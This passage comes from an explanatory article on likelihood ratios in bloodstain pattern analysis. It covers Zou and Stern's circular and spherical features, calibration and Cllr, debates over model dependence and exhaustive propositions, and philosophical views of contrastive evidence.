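Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in recordings of epileptic seizures in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*. They left out one type of seizure at a time and tried seven detection methods. A recording of the missing type scored as more unusual than one of a trained type only 54% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For rare types that were never in the training data, the best method reached 66%. Some of this success may have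 come from detecting new patients rather than new seizure types. For one type, the figure was 60% for patients absent from training and 51% for patients whose other seizures the network had already seen.

Bloodstain researchers could include a comparable control. The public impact patterns came from two devices, and a program trained on impact patterns from one device should accept those from the other as impact. If it rejected them as often as it rejected patterns from a mechanism left out of training, it would be responding to the device.

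The examples used for tuning also have to be separate from those used for testing. In their study of plankton images, Chen and colleagues used different unknown categories for the two purposes. For bloodstains, a team that adjusted its threshold until the program rejected drips would have to report the result for another mechanism, such as coughs. The number of test patterns also matters. Even if the program rejected every one of 50 left-out patterns, its true rate of false acceptance could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

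## How is a likelihood ratio computed from a bloodstain pattern?

About a hundred examples are too few to estimate the probability of a whole bloodstain image. So to compute a likelihood ratio for gunshot against blow, Zou and Stern reduced each pattern to two features, estimated how those features vary under each mechanism, and divided the probability density under one mechanism by the density under the other. They call the result a demonstration rather than a definitive calculation.

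### From stains to directions

The first steps resemble those of the classifiers, except in how the program treats stains that have run together. Li and Shen's program fits a single ellipse to each connected region of blood. Zou and Stern's program cuts the region's outline at dents, which often mark where two stains meet, and matches each piece with an ellipse from a pool of candidates. It discards regions that ellipses fit badly. Zou and Stern also dropped any pattern with five ellipses or fewer, which removed three gunshot patterns and left 52 gunshot and 59 impact patterns.

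Each ellipse has a centre, two radii and a slope φ, the angle of its long axis. The ratio of the radii gives the impact angle α. All the features are computed from φ and α, so the model does not directly use the stains' positions or sizes, although mean stain area was the most useful feature in Li and Shen's classifier.

Since ordinary averages fail for angles, Zou and Stern use circular statistics, which treats each angle β as an arrow of length 1 with coordinates (cos β, sin β). Averaging the coordinates gives a mean arrow. Its direction is the average angle, and its length, R̄, is close to 1 when the angles agree. The circular variance is

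Var[β] = 1 − R̄ = 1 − √((mean of cos β)² + (mean of sin β)²).

For angles of 2 and 358 degrees, the sines cancel and both cosines are 0.9994, so the mean arrow points to 0 degrees and the variance is 0.0006. If the angles are spread evenly around the circle, the arrows cancel completely and the variance is 1.

Slopes must also be doubled, because an ellipse shows the line along which a drop travelled but not its direction along that line. Slopes of 1 and 179 degrees belong to nearly parallel stains, and doubling them gives 2 and 358 degrees, which the formula correctly treats as close together. A stain's tail can show the direction of travel, but relying on tails would have meant leaving out every stain without a clear one.

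The circular variances of φ and α are Zou and Stern's first pair of features, the "circular" pair. They describe the two angles separately and miss any relation between them. The second, "spherical" pair combines the angles into an arrow of length 1 in three dimensions:

m = (−cos α cos 2φ, −cos α sin 2φ, −sin α).

Apart from the doubling of φ, this is the direction in which the drop was moving when it landed. The program then adds up the products of these arrows over all n stains to form a 3 × 3 table, the scatter matrix:

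T = Σ m mᵀ.

The eigenvalues of this matrix, t₁ ≥ t₂ ≥ t₃, measure how strongly the arrows line up with each of three perpendicular directions. If all the arrows coincided, t₁ would equal n and the other two would be 0. In a real pattern the arrows cluster around one direction, and t₂ and t₃ describe the spread around it. The ratio t₃/t₂ is near 1 if the cluster is round and near 0 if it is stretched into a band. Zou and Stern measure symmetry by this ratio and dispersion by the determinant of T, which is the product t₁t₂t₃.

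The determinant also depends on the number of stains, because the published formula adds up the contributions without dividing by n. If two patterns have the same mix of directions but one has 100 stains and the other has 10,000, their determinants differ by a factor of a million. Stain counts in these data sets vary greatly, and they may reflect how much blood the apparatus held as well as what struck it. If the spherical features do better than the circular ones, stain count may be part of the reason.

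### Two densities and their ratio

Zou and Stern model each pair of features with a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit. Three of the four features can only take values between 0 and 1, so the program first stretches them with the logit function,

logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x)),

which turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.99 into 4.6. For the determinant, which can be any positive number, it takes the logarithm.

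The model for each mechanism is then a bivariate normal distribution, a bell-shaped hill over the plane of the two features. As in the quadratic discriminant, the means μ and the covariance matrix Σ come from the training patterns. The height of the hill at a pattern's features f is

p(f) = exp(−½ (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)) ÷ (2π √|Σ|),

and the LR is the height of the gunshot hill divided by the height of the impact hill at the same point.

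Here is a calculation with invented parameters and no correlation between the features.

| Mechanism | Logit of slope variance: mean (standard deviation) | Logit of impact-angle variance: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Gunshot | 2 (1) | −3.5 (0.25) |
| Impact | 1 (1) | −3 (0.5) |

Suppose the slopes in a new pattern have a circular variance of 0.82 and the impact angles one of 0.037. (Impact angles run only from 0 to 90 degrees, so their circular variance cannot exceed about 0.29.) The logits are about 1.5 and −3.25. The pattern is therefore 0.5 and 1 standard deviations from the gunshot means, and 0.5 and 0.5 from the impact means. The densities are

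gunshot: exp(−½ (0.5² + 1²)) ÷ (2π × 1 × 0.25) = 0.341

impact: exp(−½ (0.5² + 0.5²)) ÷ (2π × 1 × 0.5) = 0.248

and the LR is 0.341 ÷ 0.248, or about 1.4. It slightly favours gunshot even though the pattern is closer, in standard deviations, to the average impact pattern. The gunshot patterns are packed more tightly, so their hill is taller.

The logarithm of this LR is the difference between the two scores of a quadratic discriminant that gives both categories equal weight. Labeling a pattern "gunshot" when the LR is above 1 and "impact" when it is below 1 therefore amounts to using the same kind of classifier as Arthur and colleagues, with the same forced choice. The LR approach differs in that the expert reports the number instead of a label.

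### What the test found

To test the model, Zou and Stern left out one pattern at a time, fitted the two distributions to the other 110, and computed an LR for the one left out. With circular features the LR favoured the wrong mechanism for 30 of the 111 patterns (27%), and with spherical features for 18 (16%). Some of these LRs were close to 1 and so only slightly misleading, and the table separates them from the stronger ones.

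| Features | True mechanism | LR below 0.5 | LR from 0.5 to 2 | LR above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Gunshot | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Circular | Impact | 27 | 22 | 10 |
| Spherical | Gunshot | 6 | 7 | 39 |
| Spherical | Impact | 39 | 15 | 5 |

(A preprint of the article has 7 where this table has 15, but with 7 the row adds up to only 51 patterns.) With spherical features, 11 patterns had an LR that favoured the wrong mechanism by more than 2 to 1. Some LRs in the study were above 100 or below 0.01.

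Zou and Stern also report the area under the ROC curve, which was 0.795 for circular features and 0.893 for spherical ones. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen gunshot pattern has a higher LR than a randomly chosen impact pattern, so 0.5 would mean that the LRs do not separate the two mechanisms. It depends only on the order of the LRs, so multiplying them all by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though the LRs reported to a jury would then be far too high.

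In a Tippett plot, one curve gives the share of gunshot patterns with an LR at or below each value, and the other gives the share of impact patterns with an LR at or above it. At an LR of 1, the heights of the curves are the error rates for the two mechanisms. With circular features, these are 19% for gunshots and 34% for impacts, so the curves cross to the right of 1, which suggests that the LRs tend to favour gunshot. With spherical features, the rates are 15% and 17%, and the curves cross almost at 1. Further from 1, the curves show how often an LR strongly favours the wrong mechanism.

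Speed seems to explain many of the errors. With spherical features, eight of the ten impact patterns whose LR favoured gunshot came from the faster blows, and five of the eight gunshot patterns whose LR favoured impact came from the lower speed level. Gunshot patterns had, on average, more varied slopes but less varied impact angles, and Zou and Stern suggest that this is because a gunshot usually produces faster droplets. If they are right, the features partly reflect droplet speed, which is only a rough guide to the mechanism. A hard blow could then produce an LR in favour of gunshot, which is a problem because an investigator might want the program to tell a violent beating from a shooting.

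Each of the 111 patterns came from either a gunshot or a blow, so the results measure how well the LR separates the two mechanisms, as a classifier's accuracy does. Zou and Stern recommend the LR for its advantage over forced choice, but these results do not test that advantage.

### Turning a classifier's output into a likelihood ratio

Any two-category classifier that gives probabilities can also give an LR. Its probabilities are posterior probabilities, and the prior odds built into them are normally the proportions of the two categories in the training data. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

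LR = (P(gunshot | x) ÷ P(impact | x)) ÷ (training proportion of gunshots ÷ training proportion of impacts).

Li and Shen's data had 65 gunshot and 49 impact patterns, so the training odds were about 1.33. If their program gave a pattern a 93% probability of being a gunshot, the posterior odds would be 13.3 and the LR would be 10. Had the training set contained nine gunshots for every blow, the same evidence would have produced a probability of nearly 99%, but the LR would still be 10. (If the researchers had weighted the categories equally during training, there would be nothing to divide out.)

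Choosing between a classifier and an LR is therefore mainly a choice about how to report what a program has computed. However, a classifier trained only to separate two categories yields just the ratio, whereas Zou and Stern's model also yields each density separately, which a goodness-of-fit check needs.

The LR is only as accurate as the probability used to calculate it. If a program assigns a 93% probability of gunshot to patterns that turn out to be gunshots 75% of the time, the resulting LR of 10 should have been about 2.3. LRs are well calibrated if they match test results, so that an LR of about 20 occurs 20 times as often among gunshot patterns as among impact patterns.

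### Calibration

Forensic scientists have worked this out in more detail for phones than for blood. McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues (2025), in *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones*, asked whether the movement records on a phone can show what its owner was doing. Fourteen people carried four iPhones each through 19 activities, among them running, punching a bag and riding a tram. For every pair of activities, the researchers trained a boosted-tree program to give each minute of data a score s. They then passed the score through a logistic curve,

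c(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−w(s − m))),

choosing w and m so that the results matched the observed frequencies as closely as possible. They treated c(s) as the posterior probability of the first activity, converted it to odds and divided by the training odds. Finally, they capped the most extreme LRs, because the data at the extremes were too sparse to support them.

Their main measure of success was the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. For gunshots and blows it would be

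Cllr = ½ × (average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over gunshot patterns + average of log₂(1 + LR) over impact patterns).

A perfect program has a Cllr of 0. A program that always gives an LR of 1 provides no information and has a Cllr of exactly 1, so a program with a Cllr above 1 does worse on this measure than one that provides no information. The penalty for an LR that favours the wrong mechanism grows with the strength of the mistake, from 1.6 for an LR of 2 to 1 to 6.7 for an LR of 100 to 1.

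To find out how much of the Cllr comes from poor calibration, researchers replace the LRs with the best-calibrated set that keeps them in the same order. The Cllr that remains is due to imperfect discrimination, and the reduction is the part due to poor calibration. For trains against trams, McCarthy and colleagues found a Cllr of 1.02, with 0.94 from discrimination and 0.08 from calibration. Discrimination was poor because the phones recorded much the same thing on both. Of the 171 pairs, 167 had a Cllr below 1, and trains against trams was one of the four that did not.

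The most accurate programs did not give the best LRs. Random forests were right 86.6% of the time and XGBoost, the method Li and Shen used for bloodstains, 86.2%. The program that McCarthy and colleagues chose was right 85.0% of the time, but it had a lower (better) average Cllr of 0.50, against 0.61 for random forests and 0.76 for XGBoost. Single decision trees were right 83% of the time, but their average Cllr was 1.3, which is worse than reporting an LR of 1 in every case. We therefore can't infer much from Li and Shen's 93% accuracy about whether their program's probabilities would make good LRs.

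McCarthy and colleagues put each person's data entirely in either the training set or the test set, so the program was never tested on someone whose walk it had been trained on. When they also tested on a phone model absent from training, the Cllr rose by 0.04 on average. Zou and Stern's test was easier in this respect, because the other patterns from the same apparatus as the test pattern stayed in the training set. Like Zou and Stern, though, McCarthy and colleagues tested each pair of activities only on minutes of data from one of the two.

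Zou and Stern did not report a Cllr, but their counts allow a rough check. With spherical features, 75% of gunshot patterns and 8% of impact patterns had an LR above 2. The ratio of those shares is about 9, which is compatible with LRs that are all above 2. With only 59 impact patterns, the same check cannot support an LR of 100. Even if every gunshot pattern and no impact pattern had received an LR that high, the true rate among impact patterns could still be about 5%, so the ratio could be as low as about 20.

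### Fitting the densities or fixing the ratio

Forensic statisticians call Zou and Stern's LR feature-based because it comes from a model of the features under each proposition. The iPhone LRs are score-based because the program first reduces the data to a score and then estimates an LR from that score. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, explains why score-based LRs are more common. Real measurements seldom follow a normal distribution closely, and a poor fit produces badly calibrated LRs. Researchers can recalibrate them afterwards, but the corrected number is no longer the ratio of the two modelled probabilities.

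Vergeer tried to avoid the need for recalibration in a model that used chemical measurements from 1,053 glass panels to assess whether two fragments came from the same panel. The model used normal distributions for the variation within a panel and between panels. The parameters of such a model are usually set to make the training data as probable as possible. Vergeer instead trained the model as a neural network, adjusting the parameters to reduce the Cllr directly. The best version had an average Cllr of 0.034 on test data, compared with 0.15 for an earlier feature-based model on similar glass. A conventional model with recalibration still did better, at 0.022.

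Averages like these can obscure a few large errors. In a typical run of Vergeer's best model, a few LRs were high for glass fragments from different panels, wrongly supporting a common source. For anyone whose prior odds of a common source were 1 to 1,000 or lower, using the LRs was worse than ignoring the glass.

The same training could be applied to Zou and Stern's model, but there are two problems. The first is that there are only 111 bloodstain patterns, each a single example of its mechanism. Every glass fragment, by contrast, can be compared with fragments from all the other panels, so a thousand panels provide a very large number of training pairs. The second problem is that training can distort the densities. Vergeer found that on several of the model's axes, training had pushed the fitted variance far above the variance of the data, because this improved the LRs. A density distorted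 in this way may help produce a good ratio, but it no longer shows how unusual a pattern is for its mechanism. This matters for bloodstains because the true mechanism may be missing from the comparison.

### Propositions that cover many times or speeds

In the examples so far, each mechanism has one distribution. Many propositions are looser than that. Attinger, De Brabanter and Champod (2021), in *Using the likelihood ratio in bloodstain pattern analysis*, imagine a case about when a pool of blood formed. A physical model of drying, applied to photographs of the pool, puts its age at 480 minutes with a standard deviation of 18. The prosecution says that the pool is less than 420 minutes old and the defence says that it is older. Attinger and colleagues take a normal distribution with mean 480 and standard deviation 18 and divide the area below 420 by the area above it:

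0.00043 ÷ 0.99957 = 1/2330.

They conclude that the findings are 2,330 times more likely if the defence is right.

The calculation does not support that conclusion. An LR compares the probability of the evidence, here the estimate of 480 minutes, under each proposition. In this calculation, the estimate is fixed and the age of the pool varies. The two areas are therefore the probabilities of the propositions given the estimate, if every age was considered equally probable beforehand. Their ratio is the posterior odds under a flat prior. Reading it as an LR transposes the conditional, a mistake that the same article warns against.

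To get an LR, one has to ask how probable an estimate of 480 would be if the prosecution were right. That depends on which age below 420 is the true one, since the model would be much more likely to give 480 for a pool of 415 minutes than for one of 60. The probability is an average over the possible ages t:

P(480 | prosecution) = ∫ p(480 | t) w(t) dt, for t from 0 to 420,

where w(t) says how probable each age is if the prosecution is right. The defence needs a similar average over ages above 420. Suppose the pool could be up to 24 hours old, with every age equally probable. The prior odds are then 420 to 1,020, and dividing 1/2330 by them gives an LR of about 1/960. With an upper limit of 14 hours, the two ranges are equally long and the LR is 1/2330 after all. If the prosecution says exactly 410 minutes and the defence exactly 430, it is only 1/41.

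All of these LRs favour the defence, so the error would not have reversed the conclusion here. Attinger and colleagues also say that the example needs no prior. That is true of the prior odds between the two propositions, but the example still needs a distribution of ages within each proposition.

Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, give the general rule. If each proposition covers several scenarios, then

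LR = Σ wᵢ P(E | scenario i of H₁) ÷ Σ vⱼ P(E | scenario j of H₂),

where the weights within each proposition add up to 1. (Zou and Stern use the same kind of average to combine several mechanisms into one alternative.)

The proposition "a blow caused the stains" covers blows of every speed, so the density it gives a pattern depends on how probable each speed is. Suppose a pattern's features have a density of 0.40 under gunshot, 0.30 under a fast blow and 0.02 under a slow one. If fast and slow blows are equally probable, the density under "blow" is 0.16 and the LR for gunshot is 2.5. If 90% of blows are slow, the LR rises to 8.3, and if 90% are fast, it falls to 1.5. Zou and Stern never explicitly chose weights for the speeds, so their impact distribution reflects the mixture the experimenters happened to use. A case with evidence of an unusually violent beating would need a different mixture.

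### How far the number depends on the model

The choice of weights is one of several that affect an LR, and Lund and Iyer think experts often hide how much these choices matter. They use a textbook example that compares the refractive index of glass from a suspect with that of a broken window. The same measurements gave LRs of 196, 184 or 72, depending on how heavily the analyst smoothed a survey of 2,269 glass samples. A goodness-of-fit test could not show which LR was right, because many different distributions fit the survey acceptably. Lund and Iyer want experts to state a series of assumptions, from loose to strict, and report the range of LRs possible under each.

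Such a range would be widest for the strongest LRs, because they depend on the thin edges of a distribution, where there are hardly any patterns. With about 50 training patterns, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 10%. In the invented bloodstain model, changing the gunshot standard deviation for impact angles from 0.25 to 0.225 or 0.275 leaves the first pattern's LR at about 1.4. But a pattern with logits of 2 and −2.5 is four standard deviations from the gunshot mean on the second feature. Its LR is 1/548 with the original standard deviation, about 1/3,200 with the smaller one and about 1/150 with the larger one. The shape of the distribution is also uncertain. Zou and Stern fitted a single normal distribution to the spherical features of their gunshot patterns for simplicity, although these seemed to form two clusters.

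Lund and Iyer also object that Bayes' rule does not justify multiplying a juror's prior odds by an expert's LR, because the rule combines prior odds and an LR that belong to the same person.

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, call this second objection a straw man. They agree that jurors must form their own view of the evidence and say nobody has ever recommended otherwise. The expert explains the LR and is cross-examined, and the jury then accepts, rejects or adapts the number. In their view, an LR describes a state of knowledge, so it is not a measurement that might deviate from a true value. They consider it good practice to check how far the result depends on the assumptions, but they say that experts already do this and that calibration and validation studies show whether the numbers are reasonable. They worry that the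 criticism will lead experts to return to categorical conclusions, which rest on just as many assumptions but reveal fewer of them.

*Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (Lund and Iyer, 2022) quotes several texts that come very close to recommending the substitution, so the claim that nobody recommends it is hard to sustain. One of these texts, from 1992, advises an expert to tell the court that "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Its co-author Bernard Robertson also signed the reply. Gittelson and colleagues have a stronger argument about categorical conclusions. An analyst who testifies "this is backspatter" has also made modelling choices, and nobody can vary them to see how they affect the conclusion.

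Lund and Iyer suggest that a juror treat the expert's LR as new evidence and ask how often the expert would arrive at such a number under each proposition. For Zou and Stern's spherical features, a juror told only that the LR was above 2 could use the ratio of about 9 from their test, provided the case resembled the laboratory. A juror told that the LR was 500 would have little reason to go much higher than 9, because 111 patterns are too few to show how rarely the program gives an LR of 500 to the wrong mechanism. Attinger and colleagues believe that error rates in bloodstain pattern analysis, which they put at about 10%, must fall by several orders of magnitude before LRs become significant in court. That seems too strict, since an LR of 9 turns odds of 1 to 3 into 3 to 1. Both sides of the dispute rely on validation data to justify an LR, and for bloodstain mechanisms those data support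 only modest LRs.

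## What does a likelihood ratio mean when neither proposition is true?

Zou and Stern recommend the LR partly because a pattern in casework may come from neither of the two mechanisms being compared. The LR has an advantage over a classifier in that case, because it is still a correct comparison of the two propositions when both are false. But a reader cannot tell from the LR that both are false, and an LR of several hundred million can favour a proposition that is almost certainly wrong.

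### Correct odds between two wrong explanations

An analyst who classifies a set of stains as a gunshot pattern rules out every other cause, including ones the analyst has never thought of. The Royal Statistical Society's *Communicating and Interpreting Statistical Evidence*, a guide for lawyers and forensic scientists, points out that such classifications treat unknown alternatives as if they did not exist. It accepts that this can be a sensible working assumption, but not necessarily a good enough basis for a criminal verdict. An expert who reports an LR of 20 for gunshot over transfer doesn't need that assumption. If the blood came from a cough, the expert's statement is still correct, and so are the posterior odds between gunshot and transfer, because allowing for a third mechanism lowers both probabilities by the same factor.

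The invented cough at z = 8 shows that this may be little reassurance. Its LR for impact (mean z of 3) over gunshot (mean z of 0) is about 294 million, though neither produced it. The table adds coughs (mean z of 8), again with a prior probability of 1%.

| Mechanism | Prior probability | Density at z = 8, as a fraction of the mechanism's peak | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunshot | 0.495 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
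| Impact | 0.495 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0002 |
| Cough | 0.01 | 1 | 0.9998 |

Impact is still 294 million times as probable as gunshot, so the LR was correct. But anyone who took these two to be the only possibilities would have turned it into a probability of 0.999999997 for impact. The usual conversion,

posterior probability = posterior odds ÷ (1 + posterior odds),

works only if one of the two propositions must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* makes this point about the case of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died. One can compare the probability that she killed them with the probability that both died of natural causes, but the ratio does not give the probability of either, because the babies could have died in other ways.

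A proposition can also win the comparison and still lose probability. Bayes' rule multiplies its prior probability by P(E | H) ÷ P(E), so it gains probability only if it makes the findings more probable than they were overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this fraction the Bayes factor and describes it as an absolute measure of support, whereas the LR is a comparative one. (Other authors use "Bayes factor" as a name for the LR itself.) The denominator is an average over all the possible mechanisms, weighted by their prior probabilities:

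P(E) = P(H₁) P(E | H₁) + P(H₂) P(E | H₂) + P(H₃) P(E | H₃) + …

With only two possible mechanisms, the average lies between their values, so the mechanism with the higher value becomes more probable. An LR above 1 therefore always raises the probability of H₁. A third mechanism can pull the average above both values, making both propositions less probable. On the scale of the table, the average at z = 8 is about 0.01, nearly all of it from coughs, and the value for impact is about 2,700 times lower. The stains therefore reduce the probability of impact by a factor of about 2,700, even though they favour impact over gunshot by 294 million to one.

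An expert can usually report only the first of these numbers, because the second requires a complete list of mechanisms and a prior probability for each.

The effect doesn't depend on extreme numbers. In *Confusion over the Likelihood Ratio* (2016), the computer scientist Norman Fenton imagines a man who claims he can make a fair coin land heads about 90% of the time, and who then tosses ten heads in a row. That result is about 350 times as probable if he has the skill as if he is lucky. But it would be certain if the coin were double-headed. If skill, luck and a double-headed coin were equally probable at the start, the ten heads lower the probability that he has the skill from 33% to 26%.

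### Two meanings of a ratio of 1

An LR of 1 is also ambiguous. If gunshot patterns have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, as in an earlier variation of the example, the LR equals 1 at two values of z, about 1.58 and 6.42.

A pattern at 1.58 is ordinary for both mechanisms, 0.8 standard deviations from the gunshot mean and 1.4 from the impact mean. A pattern at 6.42 is more than three standard deviations from both. Only about one gunshot pattern in 750 and one impact pattern in 1,600 would be that far from its mean. With the same 1% prior for coughs, gunshot and impact each have a probability of about 50% for the pattern at 1.58. For the pattern at 6.42, each has a probability of 25%, and a cough has a probability of 50%. An expert who reported only the LR would give a court the same number for both patterns.

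*A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* (Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues, 2022) describes results with an LR of 1 as uninformative. Such results don't help to choose between the two propositions, but they may be highly informative about whether either is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two robbers, Fred and Bill, whose victim dies after a blow to the head. If the propositions are that Fred struck the fatal blow and that Bill did, evidence that the victim had a heart attack six months earlier has an LR of 1. But it makes both propositions less probable, because the victim may not have died from the blow.

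A finding can be impossible under both propositions. *Problems with the Likelihood Ratio method for determining probative value of evidence* (Fenton, 2016) considers a DNA profile from a crime scene that matches neither of two identical twins. If each proposition names one twin as the source, both probabilities are zero and the ratio is undefined, even though the profile excludes both twins.

### Must the propositions cover every possibility?

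Forensic statisticians agree that the two propositions should be mutually exclusive, but disagree about whether they must also be exhaustive, meaning that at least one must be true. *When 'neutral' evidence still has probative value* (Fenton, Berger and colleagues, 2013) argues that the usual reading of the LR, in which a value above 1 supports the prosecution and 1 is neutral, holds only if one proposition is the negation of the other. The Royal Statistical Society states in one guide that the propositions need not be exhaustive, but according to Fenton, an earlier guide in the same series contradicts this.

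Fenton illustrates the danger with the twins again. This time the DNA matches them, and one person in 10,000 shares the profile. The prosecution says the DNA came from Fred, and the defence says it came from his twin, Joe. The match is certain under either proposition, so the LR is 1, and the defence asks the court to withdraw the evidence as neutral. But if Fred, Joe and an unrelated person were equally probable sources beforehand, the match raises Fred's probability from 33% to almost 50%. If Joe has a good alibi and his prior probability is only 2%, the match can raise Fred's above 95%.

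A party can also pick an alternative that reverses the apparent direction of the evidence. In a raffle with 100 tickets, Joe holds numbers 3 and 99, and a reliable witness saw that the winning number was odd and in the nineties. This evidence raises the probability that Joe won from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5. But if the organisers' proposition is that the winning number was from 95 to 97, the LR is 0.75, which favours the organisers. *Confusion over the Likelihood Ratio* calls such an alternative cherry-picked.

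The main real case in the dispute concerns the murder of Jill Dando, a television presenter whom a gunman shot outside her London home in April 1999. About a year later, police searched Barry George's flat and took a coat. The forensic scientist Robin Keeley found one particle of firearm residue, about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in an inside pocket. At the 2001 trial, Keeley described each possible route of innocent contamination as "most unlikely", and the jury convicted George. According to the Court of Appeal's *George v R* (2007), nobody asked Keeley how likely it was that a gunman would still have such a particle in his pocket a year after the shooting.

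Keeley later considered that question with Ian Evett, a colleague at the Forensic Science Service. He estimated a probability of 1 in 100 for finding one or a few particles if George was the killer, and the same probability if he was not. The estimates gave an LR of 1. The Court of Appeal decided that the jury might have reached a different verdict if it had known this, and it quashed the conviction. George's retrial ended in an acquittal. (Fenton writes that the appeal ruled the residue inadmissible, but the judges said that nobody had asked them to decide this.)

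The judgment uses several pairs of propositions. Keeley and Evett compared "George shot Dando" with "George did not shoot Dando", which are exhaustive. A 2006 report by the Forensic Science Service compared the proposition that George was the killer with the proposition that he "had nothing to do with the incident". That pair leaves out, for example, a person who hid the gun for the killer. Elsewhere, the Court of Appeal asked whether the particle came from the murder weapon or from an innocent source, and concluded that there was "an even chance" of innocent contamination. An LR of 1 implies an even chance only if the two propositions were equally probable to begin with.

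These pairs can have different LRs even when the underlying estimates are the same. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a killer would still have a particle from the shooting in his pocket, and an independent 1% chance that anyone would have picked one up innocently. The two sources are then equally unlikely, as Keeley told the court. But an innocent man can have a particle from only one source, with a probability of 1%, while the killer can have one from either, with a probability of 1.99%. The LR for "George shot Dando" is therefore about 2, which makes the particle weak evidence rather than neutral. Fenton and colleagues also conclude from the court's reasoning that it may not have been neutral. The case shows most clearly that an LR for one pair of propositions may be wrong for another pair that sounds much the same. It gives less support to the claim that propositions must be exhaustive,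 since the first pair was exhaustive.

Biedermann, Hicks and colleagues (2014) replied to Fenton and his co-authors in a published letter titled *On the use of the likelihood ratio for forensic evaluation*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that an expert in a paternity case should compare the accused man with an unrelated man, not with every other possible father, because including the accused man's relatives would complicate the assessment for the sake of a far-fetched possibility.

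A more basic objection to using the negation is that bloodstains have no definite probability under it until someone specifies the circumstances. If the prosecution says that the defendant hit the victim on the head, the negation is that he did not. The probability of the stains on his clothes then depends on whether he was there, what he was doing and much else.

Since then the two sides have come closer to agreeing on practice than on definitions. Hicks and colleagues, who include Evett, ask for propositions that are, if possible, exhaustive "in the context of the case". They consider absolute exhaustiveness neither feasible nor desirable, but they don't want experts to omit a relevant proposition. Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, still define the LR by comparing a hypothesis with its negation. But *Confusion over the Likelihood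 Ratio* had already acknowledged that an exhaustive comparison can be impossible in practice.

Its example, based on a real case with the locations changed, involves soil on a suspect's car. The prosecution said the soil came from a particular spot near the suspect's village in Dorset. The expert compared it with soil from that spot and from Perth in Scotland, 500 miles away, which was chosen because it was close to the expert's workplace. The LR strongly favoured Dorset, as it would have for nearly any car in the area. Since nobody can sample every possible location, the post recommends comparing the crime scene with other places nearby. The result would then bear on the question in dispute, though it still would not give the probability that the car had been at the scene.

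*Confusion over the Likelihood Ratio* is right about what an LR cannot show, and its critics are right that "anything else" is often too vague to have a probability. The practical question is whether someone has left out an important alternative. In a DNA case, the obvious candidates are relatives. For bloodstains the list is harder to complete, and a laboratory would repeat the soil expert's mistake if it compared gunshots with blows in casework only because it had data on those two.

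### Evidence as a contrast

Some philosophers and statisticians would say that the LR at z = 8 involves no failure. They start from the law of likelihood, which Ian Hacking named in *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965). It holds that findings support H₁ over H₂ if they are more probable under H₁ than under H₂. The statistician Richard Royall defended the law in *Statistical Evidence* (1997), using the LR to measure the strength of that support.

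Royall distinguished between interpreting findings as evidence, deciding what to believe, and deciding what to do. The LR is enough only for the first. Deciding what to believe also requires prior probabilities, and deciding what to do requires weighing the consequences of mistakes as well. Suppose someone draws the ace of diamonds from a shuffled pack. That draw is 52 times as probable from a trick pack, in which every card is the ace of diamonds, as from a normal one. Royall accepts that the card favours the trick pack over the normal one by a factor of 52, but he does not conclude that anyone should believe the pack is a trick one, because that was very improbable before the draw.

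In *Evidence and Evolution* (2008), the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that evidence is essentially contrastive, meaning that it favours one hypothesis over another and need not support either on its own. Astronomers who measured the bending of starlight near the sun in 1919 could compare the predictions of Einstein's theory with those of Newton's, but they could not say how probable the measurements were if Einstein's theory was false. That would depend on every other possible theory of gravity and how plausible each was. The proposition that the defendant "did not hit the victim" raises the same difficulty.

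Skillful Reasoning's *Probabilistic Models of Evidence* also distinguishes evidence for a hypothesis outright from evidence that favours it over a rival. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a toxicology article, quotes a further argument for using only ratios, which is that a single likelihood has no meaning on its own because researchers can rarely be confident that they have imagined all the possible hypotheses.

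On this view, an LR of 294 million correctly measures how strongly the stains support impact over gunshot, and a reader who takes it as support for impact alone has misread it. This defence is consistent, but it gives up much of what made the LR attractive as an alternative to forced choice. A court trying a man for a beating has to decide whether the beating happened, and finding that a beating would explain the stains better than a shooting would is not enough to decide that.

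### The best of a bad lot

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen objected to the step from "better than the alternative" to "true". Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do, but they can rank only the theories that someone has thought of, and the winner may be the best of a bad lot. Van Fraassen argued that accepting the winner requires also believing that the truth is more likely than not to be among the ranked theories, a belief the ranking does not support.

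An LR only ranks the two propositions against each other, so it doesn't matter that neither is true unless someone draws a conclusion from the ranking. It does matter for a classifier, which reports the highest-ranked category as its answer. Lawyers and jurors can easily treat an LR the same way, by taking the proposition it favours to be true.

Peter Lipton replied to van Fraassen in a 1993 article, *Is the Best Good Enough?* He argued that scientists use background knowledge both to think of theories and to rank them. If their rankings are reliable, that knowledge must be largely correct. Lipton therefore thought it unstable to grant that scientists rank theories well while denying that they have any reason to think the true theory is among those they rank.

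This reply has some force for a human investigator. Someone who knows what stains coughed-up blood can leave on a wall, and who has read the pathologist's report, can judge the listed mechanisms and notice a missing one. The reply has little force for a program, which can rank gunshot against impact reliably because researchers trained it on gunshots and blows. That training gives no reason to rule out coughing, so the person who chose the propositions has to supply the background knowledge.

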